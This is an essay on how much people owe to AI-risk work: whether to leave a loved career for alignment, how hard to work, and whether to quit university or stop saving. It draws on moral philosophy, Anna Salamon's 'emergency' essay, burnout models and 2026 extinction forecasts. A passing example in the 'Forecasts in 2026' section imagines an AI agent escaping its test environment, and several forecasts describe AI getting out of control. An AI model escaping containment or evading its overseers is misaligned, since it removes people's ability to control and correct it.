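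Williams's own objection is about commitments, his term for the projects that people take seriously as what their lives are about. People may be committed to another person, a cause, an institution or a career. A utilitarian has to treat his own commitments as one set of satisfactions among everybody's, and to drop them whenever, given other people's plans, doing so would increase the total. What George does with his working life would then depend on another chemist's enthusiasm for weapons. Williams calls this, in the most literal sense, "an attack on his integrity", because George's actions would no longer come from his own convictions.

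Williams also rejects the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If George refuses, he leaves the zealous chemist an opportunity to do the research but doesn't make him take it, since the chemist would act for his own reasons.

In a later essay, "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), Williams used the term "ground project" for a commitment that gives a person reason to go on living. He thought it could be quite unreasonable to expect someone to give up such a project for the good of the world, because it is what makes him want to be in the world at all.

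The integrity argument doesn't justify every refusal. In Williams's other example, a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams supposes Jim should probably do it, and objects only to treating the answer as obvious. So saving enough lives can outweigh a deep conviction. The content of the commitment also matters, since a bigot may be as devoted to his cause as George is to his.

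### Dropping what she loves, or doing what she opposes

The older chemist wants George to do work that George thinks is wrong, whereas anyone who urges the engineer to move into alignment wants her to leave work she loves for work she approves of. The move wouldn't go against her beliefs, and since she thinks the risk from AI is serious, she might even feel truer to them afterwards.

Williams's argument still applies to her to some extent, because he lists a career among the things people commit themselves to. How far it applies depends on how much of her life is about flood defences. If she gave up that work and still had her marriage, her friends and her choir, she would lose something she cares about a great deal, but probably not a ground project. Someone who has wanted to be a composer since the age of six, and can't imagine who she would be otherwise, has a stronger case.

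The engineer's refusal is also easier to defend than George's because of who would take the job instead. George is told that a worse man will take it if he refuses, which is supposed to be a reason for doing something he opposes. If the engineer turns down the alignment post, someone who wants to make AI safe will take it.

A safety researcher's position can be much closer to George's. Suppose she believes that a leading AI company is recklessly building systems that could kill everyone, and the company offers her a job testing its models. If she declines, someone more easily satisfied will sign off the tests. Critics say that safety work inside these companies mostly makes it easier for them to keep building. Defenders reply that the companies will never make their systems safe if everyone who knows how refuses to work there. The researcher may be unable to decide which side is right, and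 she may think that joining would be wrong even if the defenders were right. Mrinank Sharma, who wrote about integrity when he left Anthropic, may have felt something similar.

Her case differs somewhat from George's because she would be trying to make a dangerous product less dangerous, while he would be doing weapons research, only more slowly than his rival. She can object to the company and still approve of all her own work there.

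MacAskill grants that Williams is right about George but thinks integrity rules out fewer jobs than people suppose. Integrity gives a person no reason to refuse a job if she has no deep commitment against it, or if her commitment rests on a mistake. He imagines a climate campaigner who could work for an oil company and donate her salary to climate projects. The idea repels her, but only because people who work for oil companies usually damage the climate. He argues that if taking the job would help the climate, integrity requires her to get over her repugnance. His historical example is Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm, hated it, and used the money to support Marx. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

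The same reasoning seems to apply to George. If he opposes chemical weapons because of what they do to people, and his taking the job would delay them, then he has misunderstood his own commitment too. MacAskill also praises Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. George could do something similar on a smaller scale. To defend his refusal, one has to say that he is committed to having no part in such weapons, as well as to reducing their number. Many people do have commitments like this. For example, a doctor might refuse to take part in executions even if she knows that someone clumsier will replace her.

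The safety researcher can therefore ask herself whether she would still object to joining if she became convinced that it would lower the risk. If so, she has George's reason for refusing; otherwise, her objection was a prediction about results. The engineer has no such objection to alignment work, so her defence has to rest on what she would lose by doing it.

### From a pond to a career

In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries have to give up far more than they think. He imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in would ruin his clothes, but he obviously ought to do it. The Tablet's *Should you save a child in danger?* retells the story with a new suit and a job interview, and reaches the same conclusion.

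Singer drew from such cases the general principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He held that neither distance nor the presence of other people who could help reduces this obligation. Losing a beloved profession is not comparable to thousands of deaths, so by this principle the engineer must move.

Singer also offered a weaker version for readers who found that too strict: we must prevent very bad things unless doing so would sacrifice something morally significant. He was thinking of money, and he thought even this version would transform people's lives, because the things they buy, such as new clothes, are not morally significant. But a profession that someone has built her life around quite possibly is morally significant. If so, the engineer can stay in hers under the weaker principle, though she may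 have to give away much of her salary.

Rescuing the child from the pond differs from her choice in ways that could matter. The rescuer is nearly certain to succeed, loses a suit and an hour, and can then go home. She would give up decades for a small chance of making a difference.

Norman Care applied a similar idea to work in "Career Choice" (1984). He argued that able and fortunate people must put service to others before self-realization when they choose a career, in a world where so many people live in misery and no institution reliably helps them. He acknowledged the sacrifice this involves, writing that "one may be, in important part, one's career".

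Care's argument is less demanding of the engineer than Singer's stronger principle, since putting service first isn't the same as doing the most good. Flood defences serve people who would otherwise drown, but a person who designs casinos because she loves the work would find it much harder to meet Care's standard. Care later called his outlook shared-fate individualism. Kovac (2007) adapts it for scientists, arguing that they should choose research that serves others where possible. But Kovac presents this as a moral ideal that inspires people to improve the world, beyond the rules that forbid bad conduct. If service is such an ideal, someone can fall short of it without doing wrong.

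### What a person may keep for herself

The demandingness objection is that a moral theory is wrong, or at least not binding, if it requires too much of people. Cholbi, in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, raises it against the view that everyone must take the job in which they would do the most good. He quotes Care on how closely people identify with their careers but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that choosing a career is like choosing whom to marry, because it helps determine who one will become. In his example, Stella proposes to Truman. Her family and friends would be delighted if he accepted, and their combined happiness would exceed his misery, but nobody thinks he has to marry her.

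The comparison supports some freedom to refuse, but perhaps less than it appears to. Truman would have to promise love he doesn't feel, while an unenthusiastic alignment researcher only has to do her job properly. People often take jobs for the pension without anyone thinking they have betrayed themselves. Truman's refusal would also be harder to accept if 8,000 people would die as a result.

Cholbi's other example shows how the demand can build up. Gina, a biochemist, has two job offers. She could do laboratory research in immunology, which she would enjoy, or lobby officials to approve a drug that could help prolong the lives of hundreds of premature babies a year. Suppose the drug is approved, and then another company has another life-saving drug. Gina has to lobby again, and she may never get back to the laboratory. The engineer faces the same prospect, because the argument for working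 on one alignment problem would still apply to the next after she solved the first.

Susan Wolf made a different complaint in "Moral Saints" (1982). She defined a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were saints. A person who devotes every spare hour to relieving suffering has no time to learn the oboe, read long novels or improve her tennis, and her sense of humour may suffer too. Wolf thought we have reasons to admire and want less than perfectly moral lives, and that moral reasons aren't the only ones that count in deciding how to live. Her argument therefore gives the engineer a reason to keep her job, but not quite a moral permission.

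Samuel Scheffler tried to make the permission part of morality. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), he proposed an agent-centred prerogative, which allows people to give their own interests extra weight. In a simplified version of his rule, someone may decline to do the most good if the benefit to others is no more than M times the loss to her, where M is some number.

The engineer can try this with invented figures. Suppose moving to alignment would make her remaining working life duller, a loss equivalent to 10 years of good life, and each life she saves is worth 40 years. She would save 240 people in alignment and 200 in flood defences, so moving would save 40 more lives, or 40 × 40 = 1,600 years.

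- If M is 100, her loss counts as 10 × 100 = 1,000 years. That is less than 1,600, so she must move.
- If M is 200, her loss counts as 10 × 200 = 2,000 years, and she may stay.

She may move in either case, because the prerogative allows people to favour themselves but doesn't require it, which leaves room for supererogatory acts. But Scheffler didn't give a value for M, and nobody knows how to measure one. The rule is mainly useful for showing that a real permission can have a limit.

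### Too demanding for whom?

Shelly Kagan thinks there is no such permission. He objected that Scheffler's rule allows far too much. With M at 200, a gain to the engineer worth three months of good life counts as 50 years. The rule compares only the sizes of gains and losses, so it would let the engineer kill a stranger with 40 years left to live to get that gain. Scheffler could add a ban on causing harm, but in the same book he argued that such bans are very hard to justify.

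In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Kagan attacked the idea of moral options, meaning permissions to do less than the best. If the engineer's love of her work outweighs the lives she could save, then she would apparently be making a mistake by giving the work up, yet most people would admire her for it. If it doesn't outweigh the lives, it is unclear why she may act on it. Some philosophers reply that a reason can justify an action without requiring it. For example, the pain of an operation could justify refusing to donate a kidney, though nobody would think the person had to refuse. That seems to describe fairly what most people believe, but Kagan wants to know what makes it true.

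He also distrusted how little other people's suffering moves us. We are vividly aware of our own losses but only abstractly aware of strangers' losses. If the engineer could picture each person she might save as clearly as she pictures her old desk, she might be much less reluctant. Her present reluctance is therefore a poor measure of what she owes, though this doesn't show that she has a duty to go.

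David Sobel's reply in "The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection" (2007) is probably the most damaging for her. In his example, Sally will die without one of Joe's kidneys. A utilitarian says Joe must donate, and critics object that this asks too much of him. But if Joe may refuse, Sally loses her life, which is a much bigger loss than a kidney. A moral theory looks too demanding only if we assume that the losses it requires people to bear matter more than the losses it lets others suffer. Utilitarians reject that assumption, so the objection can't refute them. Anyone who finds it convincing has already rejected utilitarianism for some other reason.

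The engineer can accept Sobel's point and take the other reason from either Williams or Scheffler. Both start from the claim that a person has a particular life to lead and isn't merely a means of producing good results. If they are right, the burdens she must impose on herself really are different from those she fails to prevent. Otherwise, her complaint about demandingness is only a preference that someone else bear the burden.

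Peter Railton defended consequentialism, the view that only results decide what is right, against the charge that it leaves people no attachments of their own. In "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984), he described Juan, who pays for an extra trip to see his wife when she is feeling low, though the fare might do more good as a donation. Juan acts out of love, without calculating. He would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was indefensible, but he believes the world is better when people can love each other like this. Railton's sophisticated consequentialist wants to lead the life that does the most good, but she doesn't have to decide every question by asking what would achieve that, and she would often do less good if she did.

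Railton's argument gives the engineer a better justification for keeping her marriage than for keeping her job. If she would be useless in alignment without her husband, her evenings off and her choir, she should keep them. She may also be right to keep some love of engineering that she can't switch off. But we have assumed that she would do more good in alignment even after allowing for boredom, so Railton's argument doesn't permit her to stay in her current job.

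### A fair share

In "The Demands of Beneficence" (1993), Liam Murphy limited what people owe in another way. He treated doing good as a joint project in which nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. People who do nothing act wrongly, but nobody else has to take on their share.

Suppose that keeping the risk from AI acceptably low would take 20,000 whole careers, and that 2 million people accept that the danger is real and could do something useful about it. The engineer's share is a hundredth of a career, or about five months out of forty years. She could spend a sabbatical on an alignment project, or donate about one percent of her salary, and otherwise keep working on her flood defences with a clear conscience.

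The pond case shows the weakness of this view most clearly. If two children are drowning and the only other adult walks away, the limit seems to let a rescuer pull out one child and leave the second. Murphy can say that the other adult is to blame, but the second child dies whoever is at fault, and most people think the rescuer should go back for her.

The engineer's fair share also depends on whose behaviour we assume would improve, and it is unclear whom to include. If everyone did what they should, AI companies wouldn't build anything that could kill everybody, and there might be much less for her to do. Her fair share would then be close to nothing, although the danger she faces is large. The figure of 2 million is based on the assumption that the companies behave as they do now and only the people worried about AI do more.

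Cholbi bases his own view on Murphy's. He thinks people are largely free to choose any career that isn't wrong in itself, but should choose a job within it that lets them do their fair share to make the world better. Gina may take the laboratory job by this standard, because her research would also help people and other chemists at her university could lobby for the drug. Someone who can't find such a job can volunteer or give to charity. The engineer's present job seems to qualify. An engineer who builds private marinas might have to change employer or do something useful in her spare time.

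Cholbi thinks people with happier lives and more professional choices owe a larger share. He has no exact way to work out how much larger, but the idea could count against refusing if someone has a rare gift for alignment, because she can rely less on others to do a job that few people can do.

### Giving up everything for the second-best cause

Some people are willing to make a large sacrifice, but not for the most effective cause. Joe Horton raised a puzzle about this in "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017). A building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, save one child by letting the building crush your arms, or save both and suffer the same injury. Doing nothing seems permissible, because losing your arms is a terrible sacrifice. Saving only one child seems wrong, because you could save the other without any further sacrifice. But if both judgments are right, you apparently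 ought to let both children die rather than save one, and surely morality shouldn't discourage someone from saving a child.

The reason for the second judgement is that the permission protects only certain interests. In the abstract of a talk at NYU (2020), Kerah Gordon-Solmon argues that the rescuer's only possible excuse is her interest in keeping her arms, so once she has decided to give them up, nothing excuses her for leaving a child behind.

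Careers can have the same structure. Suppose an accountant is free to keep her ordinary job but decides to leave it to run the finances of a small charity, where she would save 10 lives. She could do the same work for an alignment group and save 500, with the same pay, hours and tedium, and she would miss her old colleagues just as much. By Horton's reasoning, she may stay where she is, but if she makes the sacrifice, she should make it for the alignment group. Awkwardly, this seems to imply that she should stay in her old job, saving nobody, rather than go to the charity and save 10.

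Horton's solution depends on what the rescuer is willing to do. If she won't sacrifice her arms for anyone, she is permitted to do nothing. If she is willing to sacrifice them for one child, she can't use the loss of her arms as an excuse, so she ought to save both. If she isn't going to save both, she should still save one. On this view, because the accountant is willing to leave for the charity, she ought to join the alignment group. If she won't do that, she ought to go to the charity.

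Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, finds two difficulties with this. Nobody could go beyond duty by making a sacrifice for others, because anyone who makes one was willing to, and that willingness would have made it a duty. Selfish people would also be required to do less. An accountant who wouldn't leave his job for any cause could stay, while his colleague would have to leave because she is more generous.

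Pummer instead rejects the step from "doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong" to "if you won't save both, you ought to do nothing". His test is a more extreme case. One button saves a hundred children. A second saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Pressing either one makes you fall into a pit of red-hot coals and die in agony. You may refuse to press either, and it would be wrong to press the first when pressing the second is no worse for you. But it would be absurd to conclude that you must let a hundred children die if you aren't going to press the second.

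He replaces that conclusion with a conditional permission. You ought to save both children or neither, but if you aren't going to save both, you may save one. Likewise, the accountant ought to join the alignment group or keep her job, but if she has ruled out the alignment group, she may go to the charity or stay. Suppose she could also save 300 lives, for the same sacrifice, in a group that works on pandemics. If she has ruled out alignment, she may join the pandemic group or stay, but she may not choose the small charity unless she has ruled out the pandemic group as well.

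Choosing between the alignment group and the charity is less simple than the original case, because they would help different people, whereas whoever saves both children also saves the one. Pummer considers a version in which the choice is between one child and five others, and still thinks it wrong to save the one, though he notes that some philosophers disagree. A person might also reply that her working life belongs to her and she can use it as she likes. Pummer thinks any such right is too limited to justify saving one person instead of many when both require the same sacrifice.

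Two careers seldom require equal sacrifice. A woman who has loved animals since childhood gives up less by joining an animal charity than by joining an alignment group, and her freedom to protect her own interests may entitle her to refuse the extra sacrifice. The argument is therefore weak against people who stay with a cause they love. It applies better to someone who is indifferent between two causes and picks the less effective one because a friend works there.

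### Extinction, and a chance of one in a million

In the flood-defence example, moving to alignment might save 40 more lives than staying. With the larger invented estimate of 8,000 lives, it would save 7,800 more. The size of this difference matters under only some of the positions.

| Position | Moving saves 40 more lives | Moving saves 7,800 more lives |
|---|---|---|
| Singer's stronger principle, Kagan and Railton | She must move | She must move |
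| Singer's weaker principle | She may stay, if losing her profession is morally significant | The same |
| Care | She may stay, if her present work puts service first | The same |
| Scheffler, with M at 200 | She may stay | She must move |
| Murphy | She owes a fair share and may then stay | The same |
| Cholbi | She may stay, if flood defences do her fair share | The same |

At 7,800 lives the gain is 312,000 years, so Scheffler's M would have to be at least 31,200 for her to stay. Almost nobody gives their own interests that much extra weight. Williams offered no formula, but he thought Jim should probably act against his convictions to save nineteen people.

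The positions that give the same answer in both columns can't be right about every case. Suppose the engineer could certainly prevent the death of everyone on Earth by changing jobs. Refusing because she preferred flood defences would be monstrous, even if she had already done her fair share. Any plausible permission to refuse must therefore have exceptions.

In the example, she has about one chance in a million of being the person who makes the difference. The figure of 8,000 expected lives already accounts for this. If she discounts the figure again because she feels that so small a chance can't oblige her to give up her profession, she counts the same fact twice. Derek Parfit warned in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) against ignoring tiny chances when the stakes are very high.

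The small chance does matter to someone who thinks people's claims should be compared one at a time. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if others could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, can lead to this view. If the engineer moves, each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe falls by one in a million, which is roughly the risk of dying on a car journey of a couple of hundred miles. No single person could reasonably insist that she give up the work she loves for so little. On this view she may refuse, even though moving would save thousands of lives in expectation across 8 billion people.

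But all of the thousand recruits in the example could refuse on the same grounds. Together they would have lowered everyone's risk by one in a thousand, which is much more than the risk of a car journey. A moral view that excuses each of them leaves everybody in greater danger, and that is an uncomfortable result. Comparing single claims also fits poorly with how we think about ordinary safety work. An engineer who checks the brakes on a million cars may save several lives, though each driver benefits only slightly, and most of us would want her to take some trouble over it.

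Doubt about the figures seems a better reason for caution than how small the chance is. The rescuer at the pond can see the child, but the engineer may have good reason to think she would do more good in alignment and still have little idea whether the difference is 40 lives or 7,800. Under Scheffler's rule with M at 200, she may keep her job if it is 40 but not if it is 7,800. It is reasonable to want firmer evidence before telling someone she is doing wrong by keeping her job, especially a useful one.

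She may also have a reason of her own to help, since flood defences are useless if nobody survives. Scheffler later argued that much of what people value depends on others living after them. This could weaken her claim that her projects compete with preventing a catastrophe, but the two still compete for her time because her own effect on the danger is so small.

Being allowed to keep her career doesn't mean she can refuse every smaller sacrifice. Suppose that giving away a tenth of her salary would be as bad for her as losing half a year of good life. With M at 200, that loss counts as 100 years. If her donations would save five people, others would gain 200 years. The rule therefore requires her to give the money, even though it lets her stay in flood defences when moving would save 40 more lives.

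## AI risk as an emergency: how much of an ordinary life to put on hold

Besides changing jobs, a person might respond to AI risk by sleeping less, not saving for old age, neglecting her friends, leaving university or deciding not to have children. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), Anna Salamon tried to work out when such sacrifices make sense. She had been trying to interest people in AI safety since about 2008, and several had told her that they had put parts of their lives on hold because AI was an emergency.

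### Salamon's two tests

Her first test is how long the emergency will last. People can get more done for a while by skipping meals, sleep and exercise, running up credit card debt or calling in favours from friends, but this leaves them worse off later. Staying up all night may make sense for someone with five hours to finish a job, but not for someone with a year.

The second test is how well people know what to do about the emergency. Salamon gives the example of a homeowner who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage. She knows exactly what will help, so she may be right to work very long hours at a mind-numbing job. When nobody knows what will help, a person is more likely to need her health, friends and wide reading than whatever she would gain by giving them up.

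Salamon thought that the danger from AI might peak within a couple of years or after more than thirty. Her conclusion depended less on these dates than on her view that people had a poor idea of how to make AI safe. She wanted people to run the obvious alignment experiments and to push themselves on work that excited them. But for all she knew, most of those burning themselves out on one plan could contribute just as much, even over five years, by building general abilities. Her examples included honesty under pressure, deep scientific knowledge and practice at finishing projects in groups, even if the project was a film or a building.

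She said much the same about love and children, and admitted this was probably her hardest opinion to justify. She worried that people who put aside their deepest wishes may lose some of their ability to care about anything. In about 2016 she badly wanted a child, but decided that AI might come soon and her work on it mattered too much. She examined her feelings with every technique she knew. Most of the friends who checked on her, then and a few years later, thought the decision had worked. But she came to believe it had left her numb, and that she had only been going through the motions of trying. One person's account in hindsight can't establish the cause, but it is a reason to be wary when someone says she has made peace with such a sacrifice.

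Like a brush with death, an emergency can also improve someone's life by making her drop habits and obligations she never cared about. Salamon suggests looking at how the person lives afterwards. If she exercises, keeps her house in order and has the courage to try new things, the alarm has probably done her good. If she relies on stimulants and has no time to read a textbook, she is using up abilities she will need later.

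Salamon also reported that many people lose the ability to have serious hobbies after they take up effective altruism or AI safety. When a reader asked how many, she could name five who had told her so unprompted, and guessed there were about twenty more. Another reader wondered whether people in these circles, who are often prone to depression, would have neglected themselves whatever they worked on, and the five clear cases can't rule that out.

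### Replies from people who wanted more urgency

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, loved the essay but thought it treated AI and daily life as two separate worlds. He argued that a parent who wants her children to go to college should save money for it and also look for ways to stop AI from killing them before then. He thought many people needed nearly the opposite advice, because they were asking too little of themselves and could do hard things without breaking. Salamon agreed that there is only one world. But she replied that people often hold a belief in words without feeling it, and that those who plan to have children "after the Singularity" may have given up on having them without noticing. Her story about 2016 moved Bensinger towards her view on children.

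Bensinger also denied that working to prevent a catastrophe is self-sacrifice, since he and his family would be among the dead. He is right about the outcome, but one person's work hardly changes its probability. In the flood-defence example, the engineer's move lowers everybody's risk by one in a million, including her own. If she has 40 years left to live, she gains about 21 minutes. Some people in AI safety reply that a survivor might live for a million years, which would raise her gain to a year, but then she is relying on an enormous benefit to make up for a tiny probability. A commenter made a similar point about college. An expensive American university costs perhaps $200,000 more than a state one, and no parent can reduce AI risk much with that money. So ordinary self-interest gives the engineer very little reason to put her life on hold, and if she does, it has to be mainly for other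 people.

A commenter, steven0461, asked Salamon how an hour spent on Egyptology or repairing motorcycles could do more about AI risk than another hour of thinking about AI risk. She didn't answer directly. She could have answered that the sixtieth hour of work in a week produces very little, but that is an argument for resting and doesn't favour Egyptology over television. Ben Pace added that when nothing is pressing, people spend much of their time watching videos and improving their standing among friends, which builds no ability worth protecting. Both criticisms seem right about some of what people would give up, but they don't affect the case for sleep, close friendships or children.

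Pace instead blamed the burnout he had seen on bad working conditions and empty promises of support. If he is right, managing people properly would do more good than telling them to keep their hobbies. Salamon had heard managers justify leaving bad conditions in place by saying that AI risk was an emergency.

Buck Shlegeris, a co-founder of Redwood Research, made the most direct case for long hours, though he said he was very unconfident in it. He thought that a fair number of people are good enough for an alignment job if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. Such a person might do the most good in expectation by trying the 60 hours, even if she then burned out and left the field permanently. This is especially plausible if work done now is worth much more than work done later, when many more people may want to do it.

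Salamon agreed that he would be right if safety depended on one engineering project that would be over in a year or two, but she thought the real situation was different. In 2009 she had told herself she only needed to work hard for five or perhaps ten years, because others would then make her contribution negligible. In 2022 she still thought her contribution mattered. A newcomer who keeps thinking clearly may be more useful in two years than she is today, and alignment needs people who notice when a project has stopped making sense. If she takes the job that requires 60 hours, she adds only the difference between herself and the next candidate, and she could be useful somewhere else.

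### Sixty hours a week and the risk of burnout

An example with invented numbers shows when each of them is right. A researcher who works 40 hours a week produces 1 unit of good a year and can keep going indefinitely. At 60 hours she produces 1.5 units, but at the end of each year there is a 25 percent chance that she burns out and never returns. Over *n* years she can expect to produce

1.5 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … + 0.75ⁿ⁻¹) = 6 × (1 − 0.75ⁿ) units.

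| Years | Total at 40 hours | Expected total at 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

Long hours are better if the work will be over within four years, and moderate hours are better if it will last five years or more. The turning point depends a good deal on the assumptions. If the risk of burnout is 10 percent a year, it comes between the ninth and tenth years. If tiredness means that 60 hours produce only 1.2 units, it comes between the second and third. If each year's work is worth 40 percent less than the previous year's, long hours are better however long she has.

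The result depends most on the assumption that she never comes back. If she could return at full strength after a year off, she would average 1.2 units a year at 60 hours, and long hours would always produce more than shorter ones. People can't count on recovering that fully, but the example overstates the harm of burnout for those who do recover.

She also doesn't know how long she has. Suppose it is either three years or ten. Working long hours would gain her about half a unit of work over three years but lose her more than four units over ten. She would have to be about 90 percent sure she had only three years for the long hours to be worth it. If a unit of work is worth five times as much in the shorter case, because few people are ready, she would still need to be about 65 percent sure.

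### Forecasts in 2026

The early end of Salamon's 2022 range of two to thirty years has passed. In May 2026, Benjamin Todd told the 80,000 Hours podcast that when he visited the San Francisco Bay Area in February, many of the people there whose past forecasts he most trusted thought there could be a 10 percent chance that AI would take over AI research within the year.

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September, saying that both companies were gambling with people's lives. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn’t the Only One* (Entrepreneur, 2026) reports his warning that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving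 for retirement* (Mint) and *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* (Dagens PS, a Swedish business site) report how other specialists see the danger.

| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | AI research becomes automated | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | AI is out of control | Possible by the end of 2027 |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Above 10% within ten years |
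| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | AI causes human extinction | Above 50% within ten years |
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | AI causes human extinction | 99.9% within a hundred years, unless people change course |

These people forecast different events, and automated research could arrive years before any catastrophe, or without one. But Hubinger and Soares, who both work on AI safety, forecast the same event over the same period, and Soares's lower limit is five times Hubinger's. None of the five is a sceptic, so opinion as a whole differs even more than the table suggests.

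The answer to Salamon's second test seems to have changed less. Researchers have learned to reduce some well-defined faults, and they can now use AI to search for better methods. But according to The Straits Times, Hubinger said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for getting a system that surpasses humans to obey its creators. If even a leading company has no such plan, few outsiders can be confident that any one project is worth all their health and savings.

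A short deadline weakens Salamon's advice to build general abilities, because that takes years. A person who starts a physics degree now may not finish it before 2029. So in a short emergency without a good plan, the case for rest, friendship and an open mind is stronger than the case for long training. There are also small emergencies within the large one. If a security engineer finds on a Friday that an AI agent has escaped its test environment, she knows what to do and has little time, so she should probably work through the weekend.

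### Why a student and an official should plan for different years

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd described three scenarios. In the first, people at the leading companies are right, an automated AI researcher arrives within a couple of years, and AGI follows around 2028 to 2030. In the second, those people have underestimated the obstacles, and the automated researcher arrives in the early 2030s. In the third, present methods stop improving or larger computers become too expensive, and progress stalls, perhaps for several decades.

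Some people argue that everyone should act as if the first scenario were certain. If AGI comes that soon, the world will be badly prepared and each person's work will count for more. If it comes later, they can make new plans then. Todd thinks this argument has merit, but a first-year student may not graduate before 2029. Someone who has spent ten years rising through a government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, so it could be worth it for the student to build experience first and accept the risk of being too late.

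The table gives an invented example. The second column shows how much a given contribution is worth, which falls as more people join the field and as the contribution becomes more likely to come too late. Each person's impact is their ability multiplied by that value.

| Years from now | Value of a contribution | Student's ability | Student's impact | Official's ability | Official's impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
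| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 70 | 2 | 140 | 11 | 770 |
| 4 | 45 | 5 | 225 | 12 | 540 |
| 7 | 25 | 8 | 200 | 13 | 325 |
| 10 | 12 | 10 | 120 | 14 | 168 |

The official can do the most good now and should not go back to university. The student can do the most good in about four years, so she should spend some of that time learning, even if she achieves less this year. The best year is when the percentage gain in ability stops exceeding the percentage fall in leverage. Todd described it as the year when the rising curve of ability crosses the falling curve of leverage, but the curves need not cross then.

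Todd concludes that people should plan for a date somewhat later than the shortest forecasts, and that younger people should generally plan for a later date than people who are already established. He still recommends more urgency than he would have ten years ago. By his argument, the official has less reason than the student to save her strength for the 2030s. It doesn't follow that she should give up sleep, because his argument is about what to prepare for.

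### Effort and judgement

Another argument for trying less hard would apply even if nobody burned out. People in AI safety often can't be sure whether their work helps or does harm. A campaign may turn one political party against regulation, a weak safety test may falsely reassure people, and technical work may make AI more capable. Holden Karnofsky thinks AI safety is a great cause to work in, yet has said that the odds of doing more good than harm may be barely better than even. People in that position need to notice when they are wrong. But the harder someone works towards a goal, the more she distorts the evidence to justify it, and the less time she has to question it.

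Working longer hours could lead a safety worker to do less good if it clouds her judgement. In the earlier example of backfiring, she had a 60 percent chance of helping and a 40 percent chance of doing equal harm, so she saved 1,600 lives in expectation. Suppose that working 50 percent more hours makes her 1.5 times as productive but lowers her chance of helping to 55 percent. At that chance, her ordinary output would save 800 lives in expectation, and the extra hours would raise this to 1,200, still 400 fewer than before. If the chance fell below 50 percent, every extra hour would make things worse.

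Someone who hands out bed nets has less to fear from working extra hours. If her chance of helping fell from 95 to 90 percent, her work would lose about 5 percent of its value, and the extra hours would more than make up for it.

One reply is that trying hard can include questioning your own plans, so the problem is rushing in a fixed direction rather than effort itself. Defenders of the argument doubt that people can correct their distorted judgement just by resolving to be objective. They may be right, but nobody has measured how much working hard on alignment impairs judgement, and someone who works 30 hours a week can be just as attached to a bad plan. A researcher might correct more of her mistakes by asking a critic to review her project every few months than by working fewer hours.

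Salamon recommends similar caution about the word "emergency". Urgent messages spread partly because people pass them on before thinking them over, and con artists rush their victims to keep them from thinking. When someone claims that something is an emergency and requires a particular action from you, she suggests treating the claim rather like a request for money. She also points out that this doesn't make any particular warning false. In a later review of her essay, Pace wrote that it had made him notice how much he liked emergencies, because every move is forced and he doesn't have to take responsibility for the harder choices.

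### People who left university or stopped saving

Joshua Clymer took a gap year during his second year of mathematics and computer science at Columbia University and went to work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. According to Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), he didn't expect to go back. He thought it very likely that AI would replace most jobs within two decades, and wanted to work on safety while the job still existed and he could still help prevent a catastrophe. An officemate had left Stanford for similar reasons. Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, also left. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* quotes her as telling Forbes, "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI."

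Clymer's choice fits Salamon's advice better than it first appears, because he gave up classes for a job where he could learn a lot, and a student who takes leave can often return. Blair's fear was more specific. A four-year degree that began in 2023 would end in 2027, so she was allowing for a catastrophe within about four years. Even a student who thinks that likely has to consider what else she would do with the time, since the degree will still be valuable if she is wrong.

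Retirement savings come up more often. Mint reports that Soares has paid nothing into his 401(k), an American retirement account, for a decade. He doesn't think extinction is inevitable and says he does everything he can to stop it. In *No-one in my org puts money in their pension*, Tobes (2024) describes colleagues who make the same choice, but warns that the stories come from an unreliable memory. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum regretted all their past pension contributions after that week's AI news, chiefly the release of Google's Gemini 1.5. More than two years later, the reader may feel differently.

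Other people who fear AI do save. Dagens PS, drawing on Business Insider's interviews with six AI safety experts, reports that Yampolskiy saves as much as he can despite putting the risk at 99.9 percent, because he would rather not be poor if he survives. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, saves more than he used to because he may one day be unable to earn a living, and has put some of the money into companies that could profit from AI. If he is wrong about AI, he will lose money on them but have many more years of wages.

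A high estimate of the danger is therefore not enough to decide whether to save. A 50 percent chance of extinction within ten years, if spread evenly, is a little under 7 percent a year. That is close to the long-run return on American shares after inflation, so on Soares's figure a dollar invested is worth about as much, in expectation, as a dollar spent today. But money is worth more to someone who would otherwise be poor, which favours Yampolskiy's choice. His estimate also covers a hundred years, so he could be retired for decades before the catastrophe.

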